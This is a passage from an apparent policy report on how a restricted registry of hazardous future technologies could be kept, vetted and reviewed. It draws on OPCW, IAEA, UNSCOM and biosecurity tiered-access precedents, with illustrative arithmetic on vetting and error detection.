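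The OPCW cannot prosecute staff who leak confidential information, so it depends on national courts. Its staff have immunity for official acts, which the Director-General can waive. He may consider this only for a serious breach, when he has established who was responsible and somebody has suffered damage. Even then, member states have promised to act only "to the extent possible". If the person responsible lives in a country outside the treaty, the OPCW can only encourage that country to help. Anyone harmed by a leak also has no claim against the OPCW itself, because the Confidentiality Annex rules out its liability for what its staff disclose.

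Some of these cases can go beyond the Director-General to the Confidentiality Commission for review. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, sit as individuals and are supposed to know about fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry or data security. According to the OPCW, the Commission can hear disputes over a breach that involve both a member state and the organization, disputes that the conference of member states refers to it, and disputes between two states that choose to use it. Employees and companies cannot bring cases.

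In 2024 the commission's members worked through a mock dispute with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which serves as the commission's independent registry under a 1998 agreement. Melono, then the OPCW's deputy head, spoke of real disputes only as a possibility. Practice is sensible for a tribunal that may one day have to move quickly, but nobody can tell from a mock case whether a powerful government would accept a ruling against it.

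### Attacks from outside and from within

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports. Their hired car held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network and capturing users' login details, with the antenna under a jacket, pointing at the headquarters. They had train tickets to Switzerland for the following week, and one of their laptops had been used to research a laboratory there, in Spiez, that analyses samples for the OPCW. The Dutch escorted them out of the country the same day.

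Russia gave a different account. RFE/RL's *Russia Says Suspected Spy Actions Were Routine Dutch Trip* reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the men's visit "routine" and said they had hidden from nobody and had been detained without explanation in what looked like a misunderstanding. His reply did not explain the equipment in the car. His ministry sent the Dutch ambassador a protest note and called the affair a provocation. The Dutch published photographs, a rental contract and a taxi receipt from a street behind a GRU barracks.

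The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands, which is responsible for protecting its headquarters as the host country, and said it had noticed more hostile activity on its networks since early that year. The Dutch had relied partly on intelligence from a partner service. An international registry would need a host as able and willing to protect it, but the host's own intelligence services would be very well placed to read it. Russia, the accused government, was also a member of the OPCW, which was then investigating the poisoning in Salisbury, England, of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning.

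A member state may not need to break in to obtain confidential material. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, part of a series hostile to the Russian and Syrian accounts of chemical attacks, reports that Russia secretly obtained the Spiez laboratory's report on the Skripal samples and that Lavrov then quoted it at a news conference. The OPCW's Director-General responded that public arguments between his staff and member states were not in the organization's interest. Under the OPCW's policy, he can ask a state to explain itself and take the matter to the Executive Council, its governing body, where that state may have allies.

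The most damaging leak came from the staff. In May 2019 a website published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma, Syria, where the OPCW had investigated an alleged chemical attack. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blames two former inspectors, whom it calls A and B. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and found that Inspector A, against instructions, had engaged university professors for his own study and told them they were working for the organization. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only open-source material, but it contained documents classified as Highly Protected. He also showed the finished assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B kept contacting staff to discuss the case after leaving.

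Neither man cooperated, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW considered the breaches serious because critics had used the document to attack its competence. It said the inspectors had worked from incomplete information, since most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. It promised more training, yearly declarations from staff and a review of its rules.

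The inspectors' complaint is scientific. According to a document circulated at the United Nations (2020), a former inspector said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened at all. He said he was no whistleblower, still held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the question. The Syrian government, the accused party in the Douma case, sent the OPCW questions about the leak inquiry in its Mission's *Note Verbal* (2020). It asked the OPCW to answer as soon as possible and to publish the questions on its website.

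The investigators were asked whether the inspectors had broken the rules, and there is strong evidence that Inspector A did. That does not settle whether his assessment was right, and a leak inquiry is a poor place to decide it. A registry could easily face the same situation if a reader became convinced that an entry was dangerously wrong and could prove it only by showing the contents to an outsider. If the custodian investigates such a reader itself, it will look as though it is protecting its own mistake, even when it is not. The OPCW did bring in outside investigators, but its Director-General ordered the inquiry and its deputy head led it.

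### The Novichok agents and the cost of leaving something off the list

The OPCW also has experience of leaving a hazard off a list because listing it might be dangerous. The Soviet Union developed a group of nerve agents called Novichoks from the 1970s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) recount in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, fearing that publicity would expose intelligence sources and help others make the agents. When the treaty opened for signature in 1993, Novichoks were not in its public schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

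The omission did not make the agents legal. Under its general-purpose criterion, the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended to harm people or animals, whether or not it appears in a schedule. But the treaty lacked routine oversight of the agents. Members had no duty to declare Novichok stocks or the plants that made them, and inspectors had no reason to look for either.

The structures did not stay secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published them in a book about a decade before the Salisbury attack. In March 2018 somebody used one of the agents against Skripal and his daughter, who both survived. That June a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, handled a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison and died nine days later. Russia denies producing such agents or taking part in the attack.

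Members then took 20 months to agree on a change to the schedules. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia followed a month later with a rival list of five items. The Executive Council backed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February. Russia lodged a formal objection, which sent both to the full conference, and dropped its most disputed item in September. The conference approved both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the change, the first amendment to the treaty, took effect on 7 June 2020.

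The delay mattered because members do not have to declare a facility if they dismantle it before its chemicals join the schedules. A month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks had originated. If it did so before the listing took effect in June 2020, it would not have to declare the site. Costanzi and Koblentz also wanted further chemicals on the list, and called for better training and reference data so that inspectors could test for the agents.

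Leaving Novichoks unlisted in 1993 may have kept them from some government or terrorist group that would otherwise have learned of them, and such a success would leave no evidence. But the state most likely to have them was the one that had invented them, so the state that most needed inspecting had the least to learn from a listing. By 2018 the structures were in print. Secrecy had lost its main benefit about ten years earlier, but governments reconsidered it only after a poisoning. Unlike simple omission, a restricted registry could at least have set a date for reviewing the decision.

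It also proved hard to make rules in secret. The OPCW did not publish the Russian proposal, but the US Commerce Department had to ask chemical companies how it would affect them, and its public notice revealed the contents. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the underlying disputes over compliance or only hid them for a time. Consensus among 193 states did work for the narrower task of updating the list, though slowly and after an attack that much of the world had followed on television.

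### The IAEA, the Libyan designs and Iran

The agreements that let the IAEA inspect also require it to keep information confidential. Under the standard text, from 1972, it must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. It may pass specifics only to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, and to employees who need them for their work. A later supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires it to maintain a strict system for protecting confidential information, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. Staff see a country's file when their duties require it, and far fewer see papers about weapons.

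The IAEA's confidentiality is weakest at its Board of Governors. Board members receive restricted reports on Iran, and journalists regularly obtain them within hours. Diplomats have little reason to fear punishment for leaking, and some have a political reason to do it. A registry whose governing council could read the entries would probably leak in the same way, so the council should see counts, procedures and audit results, and only the registry's authorized readers should see the entries.

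In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its secret weapons programmes. Its papers included drawings for a nuclear warhead, obtained from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The IAEA had to confirm what the drawings were without spreading them. Most of its inspectors come from countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, so it relied on a few specialists from countries that already had them. The agency then sealed the documents, and in January 2004 they went to the United States, still under its seal.

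This arrangement comes closest to a working model of shared custody. The government that kept the papers already knew how to build warheads, so it learned little from them that it could misuse, and the international agency could tell whether anyone had opened the package. But a seal controls only the copy it is on. In 2008 the IAEA reported that the Khan network had held much of its sensitive information in electronic form, and nobody could say for certain who else had received it.

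Iran and the IAEA accuse each other of misusing confidential information. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. According to press reports in 2022, the archive contained internal IAEA papers that Iran had obtained years before and used to prepare its answers to inspectors. Iranian officials dismissed this as an Israeli lie. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said his staff had established that Iran had collected and analysed confidential IAEA documents. Iran rejected the agency's report as political.

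Iranian officials have long accused the IAEA of exposing scientists who were later assassinated, which the agency denies. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors. Grossi's claim is that Iran's government had read the inspectors' notes, while the Iranian claim is that inspections helped Iran's enemies choose targets. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because most of the documents that would settle it are confidential.

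### The Iraq archives

Staying power is less of an advantage when the custodian is a temporary body. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999. The two bodies collected detailed accounts of how Iraq had made its weapons, the names of its suppliers, and intelligence that governments had shared in confidence. Together, the files amount to a manual for a covert weapons programme, including the mistakes Iraq made.

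When the Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007, it asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive material under strict control. The papers went into the UN's archives in New York, closed to ordinary researchers. That August, staff clearing the old offices found containers from an Iraqi site, listed in their inventory as phosgene, a poison gas. Tests later showed that the contents were a harmless solvent, but the containers had been in a Manhattan office for about a decade.

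Sealing the files keeps them from thieves, but also from people who could learn from them, such as the designers of future inspections. Nobody left in the organization has the job of knowing what the files mean. A registry in that condition would do no good but could do just as much harm if stolen, so its founders should decide at the start who inherits the entries and who may destroy them.

UNSCOM also shows that a government can use an international body for its own ends without controlling it, if it supplies enough of the equipment and staff. In 1999 American officials told journalists that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Richard Butler, who then ran the commission, denied having allowed any spying for a single country. Iraq had already stopped the inspections by then, and the disclosure contributed to UNSCOM's closure.

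### No mandate to imagine new weapons

The OPCW and the IAEA mostly hold states' declarations about things that exist and inspectors' findings from checking them. An entry in a registry of future technologies would have no declaring state, no site to visit and often no sample. Neither agency has a mandate to imagine new weapons and write them down. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules reflect this. Americans studied a class of nerve agents called carbamates during the Cold War but did not turn them into weapons, and Costanzi and Koblentz think this is probably why the original schedules left them out. They were added only in the 2019 amendment, on Russia's proposal.

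After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's Director-General asked its Scientific Advisory Board to collect what the open literature contained on new toxic chemicals that could act as nerve agents, and invited states to contribute privately. The board's report, which has not been published, was in effect a restricted hazard assessment by an international body, and member states used its subject matter to decide which chemicals to regulate. But it came after an attack, covered only chemistry, and relied on governments to volunteer what they knew.

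Expanding that into a standing registry would need the agreement of the states that fear it most. Biology would need a new institution, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Members would also expect to read a registry they fund. Under the OPCW's policy, states have an unconditional need to know any information that assures them others are complying. If each of its 193 members nominated one reader for the hypothetical registry of 200 entries, there would be 38,600 reader-entry pairings, compared with 10,000 for the original 50 readers. Some of the new readers would work for intelligence services.

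The arrangement used for the Libyan papers seems more promising than giving one body full responsibility. A government with the right experts could hold the entries, while an international agency sealed and counted them and checked the access log. Split cryptographic keys, which several parties must combine to open a file, could provide some of the same protection for electronic records. Other countries could then verify that nobody had opened an entry without permission. But the host's own scientists, who wrote the entries, could still remember what was in them.

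## Deciding who may read it

The best guides to deciding who may read a registry come from biology, where several organizations now vet strangers who ask for hazardous data or for software that could help someone design a pathogen. None of these organizations holds a registry of future technologies, but they put applicants through most of the steps a registry would need.

### From application to appeal

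The custodian has to know that applicants are who they claim to be. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests an automated check of an email address or phone number for mildly risky software, and a video call or a look at government-issued identification for riskier software. An email check proves only that somebody controls the mailbox, so a registry should start by checking government-issued identification.

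The next check is affiliation. Publications, conference records or a company's public profile can link an applicant to the scientific community, and for the riskiest software Carter and Butchello would also require contacting a colleague who knows the project. An affiliation is weak evidence of good intentions, but it gives the custodian someone to contact with questions or later complaints. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that biological software should rely more on vetting its users, as banks do under the "know your customer" rules against money laundering. They reason that nobody can yet reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so filters that inspect content miss new threats. A registry's staff, by contrast, know what each entry contains, so they can limit what applicants see as well as vet them.

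Applicants would need to state a purpose. The terms of OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology research limit customers to the activities in their approved application. A false statement on the form, or a failure to report a change, is a material breach of contract. If a registry's titles are secret, applicants cannot ask for an entry by name. They would have to describe a task, such as choosing which detectors to fund over the next five years, and the custodian's staff would match it to entries. Even a reply that the registry holds nothing relevant reveals something about its contents, so the custodian should check an applicant's identity and affiliation before answering.

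A committee then reviews the application. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on a biology research platform, says approval may take up to 30 days. If the committee agrees, the applicant signs an agreement covering secrecy and permitted use. The agreement can deter careless readers who might lose their careers, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

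Approval should also expire. Under the American rules for listed pathogens, a laboratory worker's security clearance lasts at most three years before the government checks again. A registry could end access sooner if the reader's task is finished. Readers may remember what they read after their access ends, so their duty of secrecy has to continue.

Refused applicants need a way to appeal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees control access to people's genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The paper recommends guaranteed response times and a neutral body to hear appeals. In a registry, that body would need to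 read both the application and the disputed entry, because the custodian often could not tell the applicant why the two did not match.

### Why earlier attempts built no channel

In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, considered whether to restrict access to the genomes of dangerous microbes. The Academies' *Issues in the Control of Genome Information* describes the committee's workshop that October, where participants discussed classifying some data, releasing some only to approved scientists, and giving access to anybody who registered.

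Nobody at the workshop supported withholding the genomes of listed bioterror agents, largely because most were already public. If an American database refused a scientist access, the scientist could use its partner databases in Europe or Japan, or sequence the organism again, which cost about $80,000 for a bacterium at 2003 prices. Grading the data by risk also looked unworkable, because the genome of a harmless microbe can reveal a great deal about a dangerous relative.

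Most participants opposed limiting genome data to approved scientists, and some thought secrecy would make other countries suspect hostile research. Requiring users to register seemed milder, but scientists feared their searches would reveal their plans to competitors. David Lipman, who ran the main American genome database, cited a website on genetic tests whose use rose severalfold after it dropped registration. Nobody had settled what would count as a suspicious search or who would look for one. The committee's final report in 2004 recommended keeping access open.

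Most of these objections concern information already in circulation, so they apply to a registry entry compiled from published papers but much less to one that records an analyst's unpublished idea.

The H5N1 dispute involved that sort of unpublished result. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The government promised to set up a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. *Science* made its cooperation depend on a written plan for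 doing so.

No such plan appeared in time. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 agreed that partial publication was not viable for these two papers, because nobody could create and regulate a channel for sharing the withheld details quickly enough under so many national and international laws. American policy since 1985 had left the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classified them, and there was no settled category in between. The Freedom of Information Act might have forced an agency to release an unclassified file. Export controls exempt published science, so sending the withheld details abroad could have required a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. Countries that supplied flu viruses to the world's laboratories also expected to share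 in the results.

In March the advisers reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to communicate Fouchier's data and methods after further changes. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, so the channel was no longer needed. The advisers had asked for a restricted list of readers before there was a custodian, a legal basis or rules for admission, and while health officials were pressing for the data. A registry that postponed these decisions until it had an alarming entry would probably fail in the same way.

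### The arrangement with IBBIS

In October 2025 *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers of whether the software that screens DNA orders could recognize proteins redesigned by AI. The researchers left the riskiest data and code out of the public version. Before publication, they had arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, to hold this material and decide who may have it.

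Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, describes the procedure for getting access. Researchers apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, approved users sign an agreement that is tailored to what they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

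IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. If it can no longer run the programme, other trusted organizations take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and administration in perpetuity, modelled on a Stanford University study of AI that is meant to run for a hundred years. The endowment addresses a weakness of non-profit custodians, which usually depend on one grant after another. But an endowment can lose value, and a successor still has to agree to take the files.

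Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Several differences from the H5N1 case probably made it easier. The custodian was a private body outside the United States, so American disclosure law was less of a threat. The material was computational, and software companies had already improved their screening, so no health ministry was demanding the full data during a scare. The researchers also had almost two years to prepare, whereas the H5N1 advisers tried to improvise a system in a few months.

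There is no public record of how many people have applied to IBBIS, or how many it has admitted or refused. Microsoft says the review ensures that only legitimate scientists gain access, which no committee can guarantee. Its account mentions no deadline for decisions, no end date for a user's access and no appeal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strictly or how quickly the committee works. A registry could publish yearly figures for applications, refusals and waiting times without revealing anything about its entries.

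Even a small scheme costs money to run. One of Carter and Butchello's six case studies concerns an unnamed international organization with very similar material, which was still considering tiers when they interviewed it. It expected to spend staff time checking every user and to pay legal fees for drafting agreements and dealing with export controls. It wanted templates for these agreements, but none exist yet for biological AI tools.

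### Five levels for data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a set of Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for information about pathogens. They want to prevent dangerous AI models by controlling their training data. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data covered | Access rule | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restriction | Optional monitoring |
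| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Access logs, limits on bulk downloading, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Identity accreditation | Physical security keys, hidden watermarks in the data |
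| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | Use approval | A secure computing environment, decoy records, checks on typing patterns |
| BDL-4 | Variants that spread better, cause worse illness or evade immunity better than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, recording of where data came from |

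Bloomfield and colleagues name most of the access rules without describing them, and they do not explain what pre-screening would involve. They say more about the institutions. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants, but would apply only to new data. This limit avoids the objection, raised in 2003, that nobody can withdraw a published genome.

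The evidence for the levels comes from AI models that predict the structure or behaviour of proteins and genomes. Two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. When researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting withheld sequences and variants that escape immunity. These experiments used plain sequences, most of which belong at BDL-1, so the strictest levels depend more on the assumption that data on what viral genes do are especially useful to a model. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if such models become good enough.

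Participants at the 2003 workshop thought large datasets on gene activity were too hard to interpret to help a terrorist, but that this might change. Twenty-three years later, AI can look for patterns that human readers could not find, and data on what genes do are at the top of the proposed scale. A registry should therefore regrade its entries whenever the tools for using them improve.

### NTI's four levels for software

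The NTI framework covers finished software. It sets the level by how much a tool could help with misuse and by other risk factors, such as training on new experimental data, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, or usefulness across many organisms. The vetting then depends on whether the user downloads the whole model or sends it questions through an online service while the developer keeps the model.

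| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use the online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A predictor of whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on varied sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for a virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
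| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest risk level, access requirements are one step looser for the online service than for the download, because the developer can watch for odd requests and cut off a user. Someone who downloads the model can remove any safeguard and pass the model on, and the developer can never get it back. Similarly, a registry reader who sees only a list of defensive needs could pass a lighter check than one who sees the full mechanism, and the custodian could refuse the full mechanism to anyone without a project that requires it.

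NTI's framework is voluntary and lets each developer assign the level, whereas the BDLs would bind every laboratory through a public board. Either would be simpler to apply than a registry's rules, because the tools and datasets already exist and can be tested. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, welcomes both proposals as complementary but questions whether university laboratories will adopt managed access. Promotion committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and most still would not count a restricted release as a contribution. Hosting a tool also costs money long after the grant ends. The same incentives could discourage scientists from writing registry entries, which would bring them no publications and might bar them from publishing related work.

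### Fair access

Researchers at rich, established universities can most easily provide evidence of legitimacy. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that the usual checks work against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. They wanted flexible criteria, and one insisted that a person, not an automated check, should make the judgement. A companion article in *Science* on the BDLs, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), urges governments not to let biosecurity exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. Participants in the 2003 workshop warned that poorer countries might see restrictions as an attempt to keep the benefits of biology from them.

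Carter and Butchello also argue that a well-designed online service can be fairer than open release, because it supplies the computers and expertise that some laboratories would lack to run a free download. But scientists abroad may be reluctant to register with a service run by the American government, and one interviewee said that some fear identification could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A registry would hold a list of every reader's name and interests, which a hostile government would also want.

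The two proposals differ on how much discretion reviewers should have. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules with little room for local judgement, because vague standards led American research committees to treat similar cases differently. Flexibility helps sound applicants with unusual paperwork, but it also helps convincing liars and makes favouritism harder to detect. A reasonable compromise would set what every applicant has to prove and allow several ways of proving it. For instance, a researcher without publications could offer a supervised interview or a reference from a health ministry.

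### The arithmetic of vetting

Even fair rules will produce mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical registry receives 400 applications, 2 of them from people with bad intentions, and its vetting catches 80 per cent of bad applicants but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the others. On average, the registry would admit 0.4 bad applicants (2 × 0.2) and refuse about 20 good ones (398 × 0.05). If it judges the two bad applicants independently, there is a 36 per cent chance that it admits at least one.

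The custodian refuses about 21.5 people on average, of whom only 1.6 are dangerous. Roughly 93 per cent of the people refused are therefore innocent, even though the test is fairly good, because so few applicants are dangerous. A custodian that passed its refusals to the police or to other institutions as a list of suspects would mostly harm honest scientists.

The next table compares some changes to the system. All the figures are invented averages. The appeal row assumes that every refused applicant appeals, and that the appeal body admits three-quarters of the sound ones and a fifth of the dangerous ones. The last row assumes that the custodian chooses 50 readers at random from those who pass.

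| Policy | Dangerous readers admitted | Sound applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Original vetting | 0.4 | 20 |
| Stricter vetting: catches 95%, wrongly refuses 20% | 0.1 | 80 |
| Original vetting with appeals | 0.72 | 5 |
| Original vetting with only 50 places | 0.05 | 348 |

Appeals help most of the honest applicants but nearly double the number of dangerous readers, because they give liars another chance. To avoid this, the appeal body would have to gather new evidence, for example through a site visit. The limit of 50 places reduces the danger more than stricter vetting does, but it turns away most of the people who could have used the registry. Narrow permission would let each reader see only the 4 entries their task requires, instead of all 200. Under the original vetting, this reduces the average number of dangerous reader-entry pairings from 80 to 1.6 without denying other readers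 anything they need.

These calculations treat bad applicants as if they were as easy to judge as other applicants. A determined one would probably prepare a better application than an honest student at a poor university, so the real catch rate could be well below 80 per cent. Most custodians do not know their own rate, because a successful deception leaves no record, but they could measure it with fake applications. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained a real licence for radioactive materials in 28 days for a company that existed only on paper. They withdrew a similar application in another state after officials there asked to visit the premises. When the office tested the system again several years later, one of its three invented companies got a licence. A handful of trials is too few to establish a rate,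 but a custodian that regularly sent test applications to its own committee could eventually estimate one.

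## Assessing entries in separate compartments and finding the errors

Letting each reader open only the entries a task requires limits what a dishonest reader can learn, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. The same conflict arises earlier, when analysts are assessing whether a foreseen technology would be dangerous. A custodian that does not want every specialist to understand a whole entry can divide the assessment into compartments, so that each person judges one part without seeing the others.

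### Dividing an entry among specialists

American agencies, like the OPCW, show even cleared staff only the secrets they need to know, according to the National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*. A formal system controls access to certain subjects on that basis. A registry could assess its entries in a similar way.

Suppose an analyst proposes technology X, which nobody has built. The custodian might ask a chemist whether someone could obtain a certain material, an engineer whether one step of the process would work, and a public health specialist how many people a given exposure would kill. Each receives a narrow question with as little context as possible. Two or three integrators, who know what X is, combine the answers into a grade and write the entry. A thief who recruited the chemist would learn that the custodian had asked about a material, but not why.

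The hard part is combining the answers. Suppose three specialists each put the chance of success at their own stage at 50 per cent. If the stages are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5 per cent. If all three depend on the same unknown fact, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 50 per cent. The integrators can find out which is true only by asking the specialists why they are unsure, and any useful answer would reveal much of the context that the compartments were meant to hide. If the integrators get it wrong, hardly anyone else could notice.

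### What the Oak Ridge plant did not know

General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer held regular meetings where its scientists could discuss the bomb as a whole. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people enriched uranium, mostly without knowing what it was for. Enriched uranium was therefore accumulating at Oak Ridge while the people who best understood chain reactions were at Los Alamos.

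If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, it can accidentally start a chain reaction and give anyone nearby a fatal burst of radiation. In water, a smaller amount is enough. In 1944 Oppenheimer learned that safety practices at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, were poor. Officials at the plant lacked the latest information on how to avoid a catastrophe, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*. Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman there.

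Most of what people know about the visit comes from Feynman's own recollections, quoted in the Going Postal blog article *Richard Phillips Feynman*. Another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, had already reported problems, but Feynman thought they were worse than Segrè had realized. Workers were wheeling glass containers of uranium solution around the plant. The army had told Feynman not to explain the danger to the employees. He answered, as Oppenheimer's laboratory had advised, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety under that restriction, and the army gave way.

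Feynman told this story decades later, and it reflects well on him. Popular versions exaggerate by having him save Tennessee from a nuclear explosion, when a lethal burst of radiation was much more likely. Despite the secrecy, the designers of K-25, another Oak Ridge plant, recognized early on that an unwanted reaction was possible, and the plant set up a safety study in 1945. Knowing the danger did not always prevent accidents, though. In 1958, long after the staff at Y-12 had learned of it, uranium solution collected in a drum there and the resulting reaction irradiated eight workers.

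Still, the episode exposes a flaw in the need-to-know rule, which works only if the person deciding who needs a fact understands both the fact and the work it affects. The Y-12 workers could not ask for the information because they did not know it existed. Los Alamos solved the problem by sending someone who understood the whole process to walk around the plant. A registry could repeat the mistake if it held an entry on a hazard that arises by accident in ordinary laboratories and no integrator knew which laboratories were doing the relevant work.

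### How many readers it takes to find a mistake

If each reader of a flawed entry independently had a 20 per cent chance of spotting the error, five readers would all miss it about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and at least one would find it about 67 per cent of the time. Fifty readers would all miss it only about once in 70,000 cases.

Twenty per cent is a plausible estimate of the share of errors a careful expert would find. In the 1990s the editors of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight on average.

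The hypothetical registry has 50 readers and 200 entries, of which 10 are wrong. The table shows the effect of showing each reader more entries, assuming that the custodian spreads the reading evenly. The last column uses the earlier invented vetting figures, under which the 50 readers include 0.05 dangerous people on average.

| Entries each reader sees | Readers per entry | Chance that someone finds a given error | Errors found, out of 10 | Dangerous reader-entry pairings |
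|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 67% | 6.7 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 89% | 8.9 | 2 |
| 200 | 50 | Over 99.99% | 10 | 10 |

Under the strictest rule, which limits each reader to 4 entries, readers miss eight of the ten errors. Raising the limit to 40 lets them find about seven more. Opening the whole registry to everyone lets them find only one more and exposes five times as many entries to each reader. On these assumptions, the custodian should give each entry about ten readers.

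Real readers are much less independent than the calculation assumes. The same committee approved them, probably favouring people with similar training and careers. They work from the same briefings and may see one another's comments. If the original analyst relied on a bad measurement that only the registry holds, all of them will rely on it too. Some will read quickly because they assume nine other people are checking.

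Suppose the model is changed so that half the errors rest on an assumption every reader shares, and nobody notices them, while each reader has a 40 per cent chance of spotting any of the others. The average chance is still 20 per cent, but five readers now find 46 per cent of the errors and fifty find 50 per cent, the most that any number of similar readers could find. If five outsiders who do not share the assumption joined the fifty, and each had a 20 per cent chance of spotting any error in the neglected half, the total would rise to about 84 per cent. When readers are alike, the custodian therefore gains more by adding a few who do not share their assumptions than by adding many more of the same kind.

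Making something public does not guarantee that anyone will read it either. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected a large share of the world's websites, sat in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

### Outsiders examine a secret risk assessment

The US government has allowed outsiders to check at least one secret hazard assessment in detail and publish their findings. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS hired Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio, which completed the first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths terrorists might cause with them. DHS also commissioned a review from the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies. The resulting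 book, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), raised concerns ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the assessment's model represented terrorists.

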